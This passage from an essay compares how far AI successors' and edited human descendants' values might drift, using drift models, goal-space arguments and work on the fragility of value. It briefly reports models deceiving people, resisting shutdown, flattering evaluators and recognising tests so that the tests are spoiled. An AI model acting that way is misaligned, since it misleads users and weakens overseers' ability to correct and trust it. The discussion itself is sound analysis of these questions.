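The middle rows of the table above show this situation, in which the odds improve by a huge factor but remain tiny. Training may not fit any of those rows, however. The monkeys fail because they have never read Shakespeare, whereas a language model trained on his plays can recite his famous speeches. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to argue that training on human text does not instill human wants the way it teaches speeches. Their reason is that training scores a model's words and never scores its wants directly. They also think that an AI must care in exactly the right way to be safe, but how much value a near miss would lose is a separate question.

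Their own example of flattery also fits the argument about a wider space poorly. The wish to please whoever is judging you is one of the most common human motives, and courtiers have relied on flattery for millennia. If training reliably produced flatterers, that would show that it misses what developers intend, but not that it produces goals outside the human part of goal space. A flatterer with great power could still do terrible damage, but the difference between such an AI and a bad human ruler might be one of degree.

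Carlsmith made a similar observation about other AI misconduct known when he wrote. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person could understand, such as helpfulness, finishing the task, or perhaps an urge to survive. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change quickly. He also thought people worried about AI often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour in those situations as evidence that it is easy.

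He did not conclude that AIs have human minds. He thought it quite plausible that current systems' motives would turn out to be strange if we really understood how they make decisions, and he found some of their recorded reasoning creepy. But he wanted people to judge how human-like an AI is by its overall behaviour, not its inner workings, since human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make and can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might refuse every chance to seize power that it actually encountered, which would make the question of where its goals lie in the space of possible goals less urgent. He still considered it extremely dangerous to rely on this in AIs cleverer than people.

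### Evidence that would tell the goals apart

Useful evidence about a model's goals has to come from situations where different goals would lead to different actions. For example, a user may be slipping into delusion and enjoy being agreed with. If a model that cares about the user would object nine times in ten, and a model that wants approval would object once in ten, a single objection multiplies the odds that the model cares about the user by nine.

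Developers can easily spoil such a test by training on it. Once they reward models for objecting to delusions, an approval-seeker learns to object, so further objections are weak evidence about a model's goals. The same problem arises if a model can recognise a test and predict what the testers hope to see. Good behaviour is therefore the strongest evidence when nobody trained for it and the model has no sign that it is being observed. The second condition becomes harder to meet as models get better at detecting observation.

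Researchers could also estimate the distribution that Aaronson asked about by training many models on the same data from different random starting weights, then comparing their choices in situations far from the training data. If the choices varied widely, training would be leaving the models' goals largely to chance, as the argument from a wider space predicts. If the choices clustered, training would be favouring some region of the space, and researchers could check whether people's choices fall there too. Repeating the experiment after removing discussions of, say, fairness from the training text would show whether human writing was responsible for the clustering. Larger models' stated preferences are already more alike than those of smaller models, but they are weak evidence of what would guide an AI with real power.

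Looking inside the models would provide evidence that their behaviour cannot. Researchers often find representations that people can interpret, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI minds are very alien. Carlsmith warned of serious selection effects, since people are most likely to find and report the patterns they can recognise. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they identified the representation that drives a choice, altered it, and saw the choice change as predicted.

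All of these tests sample AIs at or near the time people make them. If Soares is right that abilities can separate a mind from its earlier proxies, AIs with similar, decent goals today might diverge once they were far more capable. Hanson also distinguished the distribution of values when we create AIs from what happens after they have evolved and grown for a long time. He suggested to Aaronson that we divide the space of minds into a part where minds converge from many starting points and a part where they drift at random, and ask whether AIs would drift where humans would converge. He said that fearing AIs more than our descendants makes sense only if one believes both that AIs would evolve beyond reasonable bounds and that some core would keep our descendants within them, whatever technology they used and cultures they developed.

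## How far a lineage of evolved minds can move

The argument from a wide goal space assumes that human evolution and culture produce minds with goals in only a tiny part of that space. This is true of everyone who has lived so far, but it might not be true of people whose ancestors spent 100,000 years editing their genes or moved into computers. If something keeps pulling each generation back towards what we want now, there is a limit to how far a human lineage's values can move. Otherwise that distance grows with time, and our descendants could eventually want things as strange as anything an AI might want.

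### Drift with and without an anchor

A small model shows how much depends on that pull. (All its numbers are invented.) Take one value, such as concern for strangers, and measure it in units of the typical spread among people alive today, with the present average at 0. In each generation the average moves up or down by a random step with a typical size of 0.1. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of generations, n:

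typical distance = 0.1 × √n

After 400 generations the typical distance from today's average is 2 standard deviations, and after 10,000 it is 10. If concern for strangers follows a bell curve, the average member of a population at 2 would be more extreme than about 98 per cent of people today. The average member of a population at 10 would almost certainly be more extreme than anyone who has ever lived.

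Now put an anchor at 0, and let each generation lose 2 per cent of its distance from the anchor before it takes its random step. The pull strengthens as the lineage moves out, until it balances the steps. If v is the square of the typical distance, the balance comes when

v = 0.98² × v + 0.1²,

which gives v ≈ 0.25 and a typical distance of about 0.5. Further generations do not increase it. The table also shows a much weaker pull.

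| Generations | Years, at 25 per generation | No pull | Pull of 0.1% | Pull of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 250,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Over 300 years the pull makes almost no difference, because a lineage takes only twelve small steps. People who expect their near descendants to share their values therefore don't have to name an anchor, and we can't tell from a few centuries of records whether human values have one. Over 100,000 years the anchor matters more than anything else in the model, so the dispute about descendants over such periods is about whether human values have one. Suppose that an AI's place on this scale is a random draw with a typical distance of 6. A human lineage without a pull typically moves that far in 3,600 generations, or 90,000 years, while a lineage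 with the 2 per cent pull typically stays at about a twelfth of that distance, however long it lasts.

Biologists use the same two models to study how traits such as body size evolve in related species. They call the model without a pull Brownian motion and the model with a pull an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. For body size, the anchor is usually the size that selection favours in a given environment, and it can shift when a species moves somewhere new. Human anchors may also shift if the conditions that produced them change.

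Random steps are also the mildest kind of change. If each generation also moves by 0.01 in a constant direction, this movement exceeds the random drift after 100 generations and reaches 40 units after 4,000. The 2 per cent pull would limit it to half a unit. Selection and deliberate editing both work in a constant direction for long periods, so they are a much harder test of an anchor than random drift is.

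### A shared brain

The human brain is the most obvious constraint on how far human values can drift. Every baby starts from roughly the same genes, so culture has to begin again in each generation with the same kind of infant, which pulls it towards a fixed point. In Lantz's account, Katja Grace suggested that AIs could have any values but humans could not, possibly because we are particular biological creatures. Zvi Mowshowitz also attributed his being broadly content with most past civilisations to the features of physical, biological humans.

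Hanson answers that anthropology shows that human values are extremely varied. That variety implies that the pull is weak compared with the steps of cultural change, but not that it is absent. The table suggests that even a weak pull keeps a lineage within bounds if the anchor does not move.

Evolved human values do change, even without genetic engineering. Bostrom (2009) wrote that the human species is not in an evolutionary equilibrium. Our reproductive instincts and our preferences about raising children do not maximise the number of our descendants, so selection can change them, although this takes many generations. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly...* wrote that selection already favours people who want children, and would favour even more those who want hundreds through sperm donation.

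Breeders estimate how fast such a trait moves by multiplying the share of its variation that children inherit by the gap between the average parent and the average person, counting parents once for each child. If the share is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1 units (these figures are also invented), the wish for children strengthens by 0.03 units a generation, or one full unit in about 830 years. That rate can't be reliably extended over 100,000 years, because ordinary selection eventually runs short of useful variation and further change depends on new mutations. But it is fast enough that a lineage's values can stay close to their starting point for centuries and still move far from it over tens of thousands of years.

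Editing removes the wait for mutations and also changes where a lineage can go. *Biointelligence Explosion* forecasts that people will rewrite their genomes at an exponential rate until they have redesigned "human nature" altogether. It expects posthumans to reach kinds of conscious experience that natural selection could never have produced because of "gaps in the fitness landscape", an imaginary map on which height stands for reproductive success. Selection can climb a hill, but it can't cross a valley to a higher one, because the half-changed creatures in the valley leave too few offspring. An engineer can skip the valley by making all the changes at once.

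The exponential rate is a guess, and most large changes to a brain would presumably kill the embryo or cause the resulting person to suffer. Still, the shared design of human brains would not prevent people from changing it over 100,000 years. After that long, a lineage would still have human brains only if its members had kept choosing to have them.

### Selection for cooperation

Cooperation might keep a lineage's values close to ours even after its genes had changed beyond recognition, if kind and fair creatures do better than callous ones in any setting. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, explained morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation, and illustrated the idea with foragers. A forager who has a lucky day shares the haul with an unlucky one, who survives and returns the favour when their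 luck reverses. In another pair neither shares, and each dies after a bad day. The lucky forager loses little by sharing, because the last part of a large haul is worth much less to someone who is full than to someone who is starving.

The evolutionary pressure to cooperate does not depend on DNA. Vallstrom expected it to act on evolving AIs too, arguably including superhuman ones. Cooperation is therefore a poor basis for distinguishing posthuman descendants from AI successors. If the pressure acts on every evolving mind, it pushes both groups towards similar values, and if it requires special conditions, both could escape it.

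It probably does need them. The foragers are rough equals, they meet repeatedly, and none can survive alone for long. A digital mind able to make a thousand copies of itself can insure itself against bad luck. Creatures that cooperate well with one another may also treat outsiders badly, as ants do. Vallstrom predicted that cooperation rises with wealth and safety, but the experiments the paper gathers have mixed results. In one, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people. In dictator games, where one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the split, players gave away a smaller share as the sum grew. In some experiments, people became less reluctant to lie as the reward for lying increased.

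A lineage that kept raising children among rough equals would have reason to keep something like fairness. It would lose much of that reason if it gave up childhood, equality and mutual need, and 100,000 years of editing is plenty of time for that to happen.

### Each generation as judge of the next

Parents who can edit their children, and who dislike the thought of cruel or joyless grandchildren, could refuse any change that would lead to them. This would seem to be the strongest limit on how far a lineage's values can move.

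Parental correction is a weaker check than it looks, because parents judge by their own values, which have already moved. If parents cancel half of every random step, the steps shrink to 0.05 and the typical distance after 4,000 generations falls from 6.3 to 3.2, but the distance still grows without limit. Scott Aaronson gives a personal example in Lantz's account. He has little in common with himself at the age of two, who had no idea of most of what he now values, but he identifies with that child through a chain of intermediate selves, each close to the next. A similar chain can connect us to descendants with almost any values.

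Reflection can act as an anchor only if it leads towards something that stays fixed while the people reflecting change. Aaronson thought some parts of morality, such as the golden rule, might be as hard to vary as arithmetic. If careful thinkers of every kind end up accepting the golden rule, posthumans who redesign themselves will keep rediscovering it. But AIs would rediscover it too if they reflected carefully and cared about the result, so this anchor would also narrow the gap between the two kinds of successor.

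People could instead limit value drift deliberately. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not die, could preserve complex information about values by correcting errors in their copies, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Much longer human lives would have some of the same effect, but might also let leaders stay in office forever. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that AI as capable as humans would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to run institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

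A library of values guarded by incorruptible machines would keep a human lineage's values close to where they started. But the machines' goals would have to reliably match what their makers intended, and critics of AI development think nobody knows how to build such machines. The strongest safeguard against value drift in posthuman descendants is therefore possible only once much of the reason to fear AI successors is gone.

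In Lantz's account, Hanson found it implausible that people would ever control AI values indefinitely, and he expected creatures with unchangeable values to be impoverished and slow to grow. He also thought that a creature loyal to its lineage would beat one loyal to its present form, because the first is willing to adapt. If he is right, groups that anchor their values tend to lose to groups that don't, and anchored values survive only where competition is weak.

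### Competition and choice

Assadi called a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread in roughly this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but they could feed larger populations and win fights over land.

Competition can also change what the competitors want. Digital minds that copy and modify themselves might evolve to concentrate better, love their work or fear doing it badly. They might also lose traits that didn't help them compete, much as whales lost their feet. Assadi drew on Nick Bostrom, who wrote about the future of human evolution in 2004 and later described an extreme case in which digital minds lose conscious experience because it gives them no economic advantage. In space, settlers who spend resources on anything besides making more settlers might gradually lose out to those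 who don't.

A descendant of ours that cared only about making more of itself would be about as worthless by our values as an AI that cared only about making paperclips, and it could evolve without any of its ancestors wanting that outcome. This is the main reason to doubt that human parentage keeps a lineage from losing what we value over very long periods.

Vallstrom's reasoning points the other way. Extra resources add less and less to well-being, so old civilisations may have no reason to colonise whole galaxies, which would help to explain why we see no sign of them (the Fermi paradox of the title). But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and well-being matters only if it affects their number. A few settlers who kept expanding after everyone else was satisfied would come to hold most of the territory. The argument from diminishing returns works only if nearly everyone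 stops or if the contented majority can restrain the rest.

Assadi named three things that could keep competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or weapons and borders that favour defence so heavily that each community can ignore its rivals. If competition is bound to determine the future when all three are missing, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three will be missing. Suppose, using invented numbers (Assadi recommends none in particular), that there is a 0.6 chance that no world government appears, a 0.7 chance that coordination then fails, and a 0.6 chance that defence then proves too weak. The chance that all three are missing is about 0.25. Dismissing the danger requires being very confident that at least one of the three will be in place.

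The present is a poor guide to how strong competition will be. Most people live well above subsistence and can keep customs that bring no advantage. Technology also changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage of it. Assadi argued that both conditions may end if growth reaches physical limits. 100,000 years is long enough to include many centuries of stagnation, in which selection could spread the institutions best suited to a stable level of technology.

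How much origins matter depends on how many ways there are to succeed. Hanson, in Lantz's account, reasoned that if selection pressures are simple and strong enough to have a unique answer, evolution will find that answer wherever it starts. Human and AI lineages would then end up the same. But he thinks the world is more complicated than that. Languages, standards and the locations of cities outlast the reasons for them, and sunlight and nutrients have supported a vast range of organisms rather than a single best one. Mowshowitz thought that stronger pressure makes things more alike, and he pointed to how little variety remains where humans have shaped the land for their own use. If the world is as complicated as Hanson thinks, human values have a better chance of surviving as a legacy, but inhuman values could also survive in an AI lineage that starts with them.

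### Hanson's charge of asymmetry

Hanson argues that fearing AIs while trusting our descendants makes sense only if some core would keep technologically changed humans within bounds while AIs drifted out of them. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* adds that if AIs are far less aligned with us than our descendants will be, then those descendants must be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even when culture changes much faster than it does now. Hanson asks readers how sure they are of that.

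The challenge is hard to meet over very long periods, because none of the anchors above clearly survives 100,000 years of editing, and the ones most likely to survive would also constrain AIs.

But critics of AI can make their case without a permanent core, by granting that both lineages drift without limit and claiming only that AIs start farther out. In the model, suppose the AI lineage starts at a typical distance of 6 and the human lineage at 0, and both then take random steps of 0.1 with no anchor. The AI lineage's squared distance is 6² plus its squared drift, which gives the following typical distances.

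| Generations | Human lineage | AI lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 20.9 |

After 300 years the AI lineage is about seventeen times farther from us than our posthuman descendants are, but after a million years the two are nearly the same distance away. The asymmetry can therefore be large for a very long time without any core. It would be smaller if Hanson is right that AIs will start out a lot like us. In that case, the lineages differ mainly in how fast each one moves and how many generations it goes through.

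After summarising the conversations, Frank Lantz suggested that someone who expects doom could say the worry is about catastrophes, not drift. There may be places in value space where a civilisation gets stuck for good. Lantz compared them to rocks in front of a canoe, as opposed to distant shores, because each generation has reason to steer around them wherever its descendants finally end up. He also noted that Hanson fears a trap of his own, in which worldwide coordination keeps our civilisation in the solar system forever and stops its descendants from changing much.

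Traps strengthen the case for an anchor. If a point of no return lies 2 units out in one direction, a lineage without a pull has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching it within 400 generations and about 75 per cent within 4,000. With the 2 per cent pull, the chance over 4,000 generations is only a few per cent, though it keeps rising as long as the lineage lasts. An AI lineage that starts 6 units out in the same direction is already past the point of no return.

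### Whether human minds converge

The best-known defence of a lasting difference is that human minds come to agree where other minds would not. Hanson described this view to Aaronson as "conditional convergence". On this view, Plato might come round to our opinions after ten years among us because he is human, while a mind from elsewhere in the space of possible minds would not. Hanson added that convergence might also depend on history. If our ancestors had started out differently, the whole path would have been different, but minds that join it now may converge. AIs will start on this path with us, so they could converge too.

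Conditional convergence would fix the main weakness of reflection as an anchor. If humans who think carefully tend to reach similar conclusions from many starting points, parents who reflect pull their children towards those conclusions as well as towards their own present opinions. Because the conclusions stay the same across generations, a lineage would return towards them after most disturbances. Minds that started outside the range from which reflection leads to these conclusions would not be pulled towards them, and this could separate human descendants from AIs even if both were free to edit themselves.

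This convergence, however, depends on the minds being human. Hanson thinks people's real objection to AI is that it crosses a line around the space of human minds. A lineage that edits itself can cross the same line in steps too small for any generation to object to. Each set of parents might make a sensible improvement, such as less need for sleep, a little less grief or more patience with dull work. After enough improvements, the descendants may no longer have the kind of mind that converges, and reflection would then give them no reason to return.

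Reflection could still prevent this if people knew which features of a human mind make it converge and refused to change them. No one has worked out which features those are, and people would also need to be free to refuse. A community that keeps grief and sleep may be poorer than one that doesn't, so whether it can keep them depends on Assadi's conditions for escaping competition. Conditional convergence is strongest for people with roughly our brains who are under little pressure to change them. That covers the next few centuries well, but it is not much help with edited lineages 100,000 years from now.

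Mowshowitz's defence holds over a similar range. Hanson complained that people demand far more conformity from AIs than from their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed that he did and thought it was right, since he treats the line between biological and artificial minds as a proxy for other differences he cares about. He said he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects future AIs to. His proxy is reasonable as long as it tracks those other differences. Being born to human parents helps us predict much of what a person in the year 2300 will want, but very little of what an edited digital mind in the year 100,000 will want.

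### Minds that evolved elsewhere

Considering aliens helps show which anchor people are relying on. An intelligent species on another planet would share none of our genes or culture, but it would probably have evolved under scarcity, and it might have lived in groups and cared for its young. In Lantz's account, Hanson was certain that our AIs would be more like us than AIs built by an alien race would be. Mowshowitz was less sure, because people might botch the job.

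Someone who would be fairly content to leave the galaxy to such aliens must think that much of what we value comes from evolution among social creatures. This basis for shared values is broader than human nature, so descendants who had rewritten every human gene could still share it if they went on living under similar pressures. An AI that has learned from human writing shares our culture but has never had to find food or raise a child, so by this standard it might be more foreign than the aliens.

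Someone who thinks the aliens would leave a nearly worthless universe must think value depends on something more specific, such as human emotions or a particular moral tradition. On this view edited descendants are also in danger, because they could lose those things even while still living in groups and raising children. The view also gives a reason to take AIs more seriously as heirs, since they learn from our books and the aliens do not. No one has met an alien, and our judgements about aliens may follow from our judgements about descendants instead of supporting those judgements. But a person who trusts posthumans and distrusts both aliens and AIs trained on human writing needs an anchor for values that depends on human descent. The best candidate is the human brain, which posthumans could give up.

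### When the whole goal space comes within reach

Deliberate self-modification removes most of the limits on where a human lineage could go. Biological descendants must still grow from an embryo, fit a brain inside a body and stay alive, which rules out some minds, but digital descendants have none of these limits. In Yudkowsky's illustration, minds are designs that fit into a trillion bits, so someone who could alter each bit could turn any of those designs into any other with at most a trillion changes. A lineage of ems or other digital people could therefore, in principle, reach any goals that AI successors could.

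The difference in likelihood can last much longer. Digital people who control their own editing are unlikely to become paperclippers, because somebody would have to want each change along the way. Moravec's remark that few people would choose to become psychopaths applies to each of them. Competition could still give them values nearly as bad without anyone wanting it. That danger grows with the number of generations, how long selection has to act, and how freely minds can copy themselves.

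How soon a human lineage could be as far from us as an AI depends on how much editing its members undergo and how quickly its generations pass. Unedited people will probably stay close to us for centuries, whether or not anything anchors their values, and may stay within the human range for thousands of years. If editing is common but slow, and generations stay about as long as today's, the brain they share with us might stop being a reliable anchor within a few tens of thousands of years. A digital lineage with a new generation every month would go through as many generations in a century or two. If posthumans live that way, their descent from us would stop being a reason to trust them not long after we could no longer trust AIs.

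## How much value is lost when values differ slightly

The drift models in the previous section measured how far a lineage's values move, in units of the spread among people today, but not how much worse the resulting future would be. A lineage could move a long way and still build a world we would welcome, or move slightly and build one we would find empty. We therefore need to know how fast a successor's distance from us, on the scale introduced at the start, rises from 0 as its values depart from ours. If it jumps almost to 1 after a tiny departure, human descent can't keep a successor close enough to us to prevent that loss, and most posthuman descendants would be about as bad as paperclippers.

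### Minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it carry a detailed inheritance from human morals and "metamorals", by which he seems to mean the standards people use to revise their morals.

Yudkowsky imagined minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part of it. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that cares about feelings but not about what they refer to would feel that it had made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of those things. A mind that places no value on experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he was not sure whether this last mind is possible.

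One reply is that any successful mind would get bored, because an agent that never tries anything new will lose to one that does. Yudkowsky thinks that, as with curiosity, most efficient agents could get the benefit of trying new things without human boredom, by exploring just enough to find a good option and then sticking to it.

He also told readers who found his claim parochial that he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and aims he could not understand. But people who imagine such a galaxy take for granted that the beings are conscious, enjoy their lives and keep doing new things, and those are human requirements. A paperclip maximiser does not value strange and wonderful civilisations, so it would not create any.

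Yudkowsky claimed only that losing any one of several values would ruin everything, and allowed that losing others would not. Carlsmith thinks readers easily come away with a broader lesson, that extreme optimisation for any slightly wrong goal tends to lead somewhere worthless. He quotes a passage that suggests as much, in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes and predicts that the value of the result will fall rapidly as the definition mutates.

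Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that minds without boredom, contact with reality or consciousness are all rather specific examples of minds that differ slightly from ours. Each of them lacks a value entirely, whereas generations more often differ in how much weight they give to the same values. Grandchildren who cared a little less about novelty than we do would still tire of a single song. So the examples support a claim about losing certain values, and anyone who fears small shifts in emphasis needs a further argument.

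### Two goods and 100 units

The usual further argument is about optimisation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what people wanted from it once they push hard on the measure itself. The closest thing to a formal case for fragility that Carlsmith has seen uses a version that AI researchers call extremal Goodhart. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Our true values and a slightly different goal mostly agree about ordinary outcomes.
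2. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of outcomes.
3. In that larger range the agreement breaks down, so the outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal is, by our values, no better than one picked at random.
4. A random arrangement of matter is worthless to us, so the optimiser's favoured future is too.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and whether that step holds depends on how the goods in a future combine. Suppose a successor has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, a and b, and the true value of the result is the smaller of the two amounts. Food and water on a long voyage work roughly like this, since extra food is no use to a crew that has run out of water. The best split is 50 of each, which has a value of 50. If the successor instead maximises a + 0.9b, it puts all its resources into a, because each unit of a adds more to its total than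 a unit of b. The smaller of 100 and 0 is 0, so all the achievable value is lost.

In ordinary cases, nobody would have noticed the difference between the two goals. If one crew has 5 units of each good, another 10 and another 20, both goals rank the crews in the same order. The goals lead to different choices only once the successor can split the goods in any way.

Now suppose the true value is √a + √b. Each good still adds less as it accumulates, but the value of one no longer depends on the amount of the other. The best split is again 50 of each, which scores 14.14. A successor that maximises √a + 0.9√b settles on about 55 units of a and 45 of b, and scores 14.12. It optimises as hard as it can with the same 10 per cent error in the weight of b, and loses about 0.1 per cent of the value. The table shows some variants.

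| What we value | What the successor maximises | Its split (a, b) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of a and b | a + 0.9b | 100, 0 | 100% |
| Smaller of a and b | Smaller of a and 0.9b | 47, 53 | 5% |
| √a + √b | √a + 0.9√b | 55, 45 | 0.1% |
| √a + √b | √a + 0.5√b | 80, 20 | 5% |
| √a + √b | √a | 100, 0 | 29% |

The successor in the top row makes two mistakes. It gives b slightly too little weight, and it treats a and b as interchangeable when we need both. The successor in the next row makes only the first mistake and loses 5 per cent, so most of the loss in the top row comes from the mistake about how the goods combine. In the bottom row, a successor that gives b no weight still keeps 71 per cent of the value. The loss therefore depends more on the shape of the values than on the size of the difference. Carlsmith likewise noted that the argument needs a much fuller account of when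 and why the agreement breaks down.

Some human values probably add worth separately, while others are needed for the rest to be worth much. Consciousness seems to be needed in this way, because many people think that discoveries and friendships would count for little if nobody experienced them. Music seems to add worth separately, because a world without it would be poorer but far from worthless. If so, a successor's general similarity to us matters less than whether it keeps the few things that the rest depend on. Descent alone doesn't guarantee that, since competition could strip consciousness from a lineage of digital people. An AI successor might lack it from the start.

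### Whether people are paperclippers to one another

None of the four steps above is specific to AI, and Carlsmith explored what follows from this in his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work that people can). If small differences in values destroy nearly all value, then most people are paperclippers relative to one another, and so is every descendant whose values have changed at all. AI successors would still be terrible, but no more so than a neighbour with the same power. If small differences are mostly harmless, then some AIs with imperfect values might be acceptable too. Either way, there is less reason to fear AI in particular.

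The dilemma has more force because some people endorse the values that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. Various friends of Carlsmith, who says he moves in strange circles, are content with the idea of repeating the best experience forever, or of giving people perfect experiences inside a machine. If they would still think so on reflection, they are in effect paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards.

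Moral theories show the same pattern. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict moral rules all oppose stealing from the poor, because they all fitted their theories to the same everyday cases. If each group followed its theory to the limit, Alexander joked, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin and the believers would spend all their time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even similar theories can diverge this way. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians an empty one.

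Yudkowsky's account of how AIs go wrong is hard to limit to AIs. He wrote that reality "hits back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals, so a mind that resolves its own contradictions could end up with any of many consistent sets of goals. Soares expects the first AIs to be messy collections of badly connected parts, whose eventual behaviour depends on the details of how they resolve that mess. Carlsmith replied that human minds are messy too. He imagined utilitarians who, after reflection, reach slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure and then regard one another's universes as wasted. If we apply this reasoning without limit, we can't trust even our own future selves, since a book, a love affair or even a minor illness might change what we care about.

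Carlsmith does not believe this, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips if they controlled the future. He argues that anyone who uses the fragility of value to argue against AIs controlling the future has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

The loss could be small for differences as large as those between people and steep for anything larger. Critics of AI could then trust other people's values and fear those of AI without contradiction, but they would need evidence that the loss becomes steep at that point. Carlsmith grants that people have similar bodies, genes, brains and ways of growing up, and that AIs do not share these. He says nobody has shown that this is enough to exempt people from the argument used against AI. He also thinks that if differences between people turn out to matter little, this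 may be a clue to how much differences between people and AIs matter. That inference depends on how alike the two kinds of difference are, and a difference in emphasis between two people may be unlike the difference between a person and a mind that lacks some human concern altogether.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the same fear would apply to human births, since if other people's values barely overlap with ours, each birth adds someone who does not share them and reduces our share of the world's power. Yet hardly anyone would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter inferred that adding AIs of roughly human ability need not be bad for us either, but conceded that this would change if the AIs were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. The example shows that people with different values can benefit one another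 when none of them can rule the rest, but it provides little evidence about a successor that could.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Disagreement about the best future might matter little if many futures were nearly as good as the best one. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in the research organisation Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that this is unlikely. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one that humanity could feasibly achieve. A future has half that value if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a moral view easygoing if it counts many likely futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts very few.

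One argument is that present agreement about what is good for people hides deep differences. Some philosophers think that a life goes well if it feels good, others if the person gets what they want, and others if it contains things such as knowledge and friendship. Today all three groups recommend health, education and money. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between these theories. It might fill the universe with blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody, which would be an excellent outcome if the first theory is right but would lose nearly all the possible value if the third is.

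Moorhouse and MacAskill also modelled the value of a future as a product of independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand reaches 0.48. As with the smaller-of-the-two rule, a single factor near 0 leaves the future worth almost nothing. But much of the bad result comes from drawing the factors at random. A lineage that kept all five factors at 0.9 would have a future worth 0.59. With a hundred factors, all at 0.9, it would be worth 0.00003. So under this model, small errors are tolerable only if value has few factors, and nobody knows how many it has.

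*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a model whose factors all lie between 0 and 1 can never give a future a negative value, although futures worse than nothing are easy to imagine. The model therefore can't show that a successor that spread suffering would be worse than a paperclipper.

One fussy kind of view treats value as linear, so that twice the resources in good use are worth twice as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach some 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value. The resources must also go to almost exactly the right use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best experiences may be far better than nearly all others, so a successor with a slightly different idea of the best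 experience could miss most of the value even while trying hard to produce it.

Other views put a ceiling on value, which a single happy solar system might approach. These views can also be fussy if they count good and bad things separately and set a floor for bad things as low as the ceiling is high. Suppose a happy society around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, and an equally large miserable one gets halfway to the floor. Then a civilisation across all the reachable stars would fall short of mostly great if its scattered pockets of misery added up to a single star system. Moorhouse and MacAskill found only a narrow family of easygoing views, in which bad things cancel good ones before the ceiling applies, and they considered these implausible for other reasons. For example, if a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled a million of bad ones, adding one happy star system would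 take the whole from worthless to nearly perfect.

Fussy views make the distance scale a poor guide. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free and wonderfully happy, with no war and little animal suffering. If these people stayed in our solar system, then on a linear view their future's distance from the best one would be so close to 1 that it would be indistinguishable from a paperclipper's. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that such a result doesn't mean the smaller future is barren. Its joy and freedom would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. If posthuman descendants built this utopia and AI successors built paperclips, the difference in value would be negligible compared with the best possible future but enormous compared with everything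 in history.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Humans would not be paperclippers to one another if their values converged after enough thought. But the convergence would have to be very precise, because on a fussy view people who agreed on almost everything could still ruin one another's futures. Carlsmith called robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

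In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted that people who share values today would still agree after much more reflection. They argued that part of today's agreement comes from social pressure. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could drive them apart. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. To want the same future, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no human has ever had, and on which physical structures produce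 them most efficiently.

They set out three possibilities:

- hardly any minds with different starting points converge;
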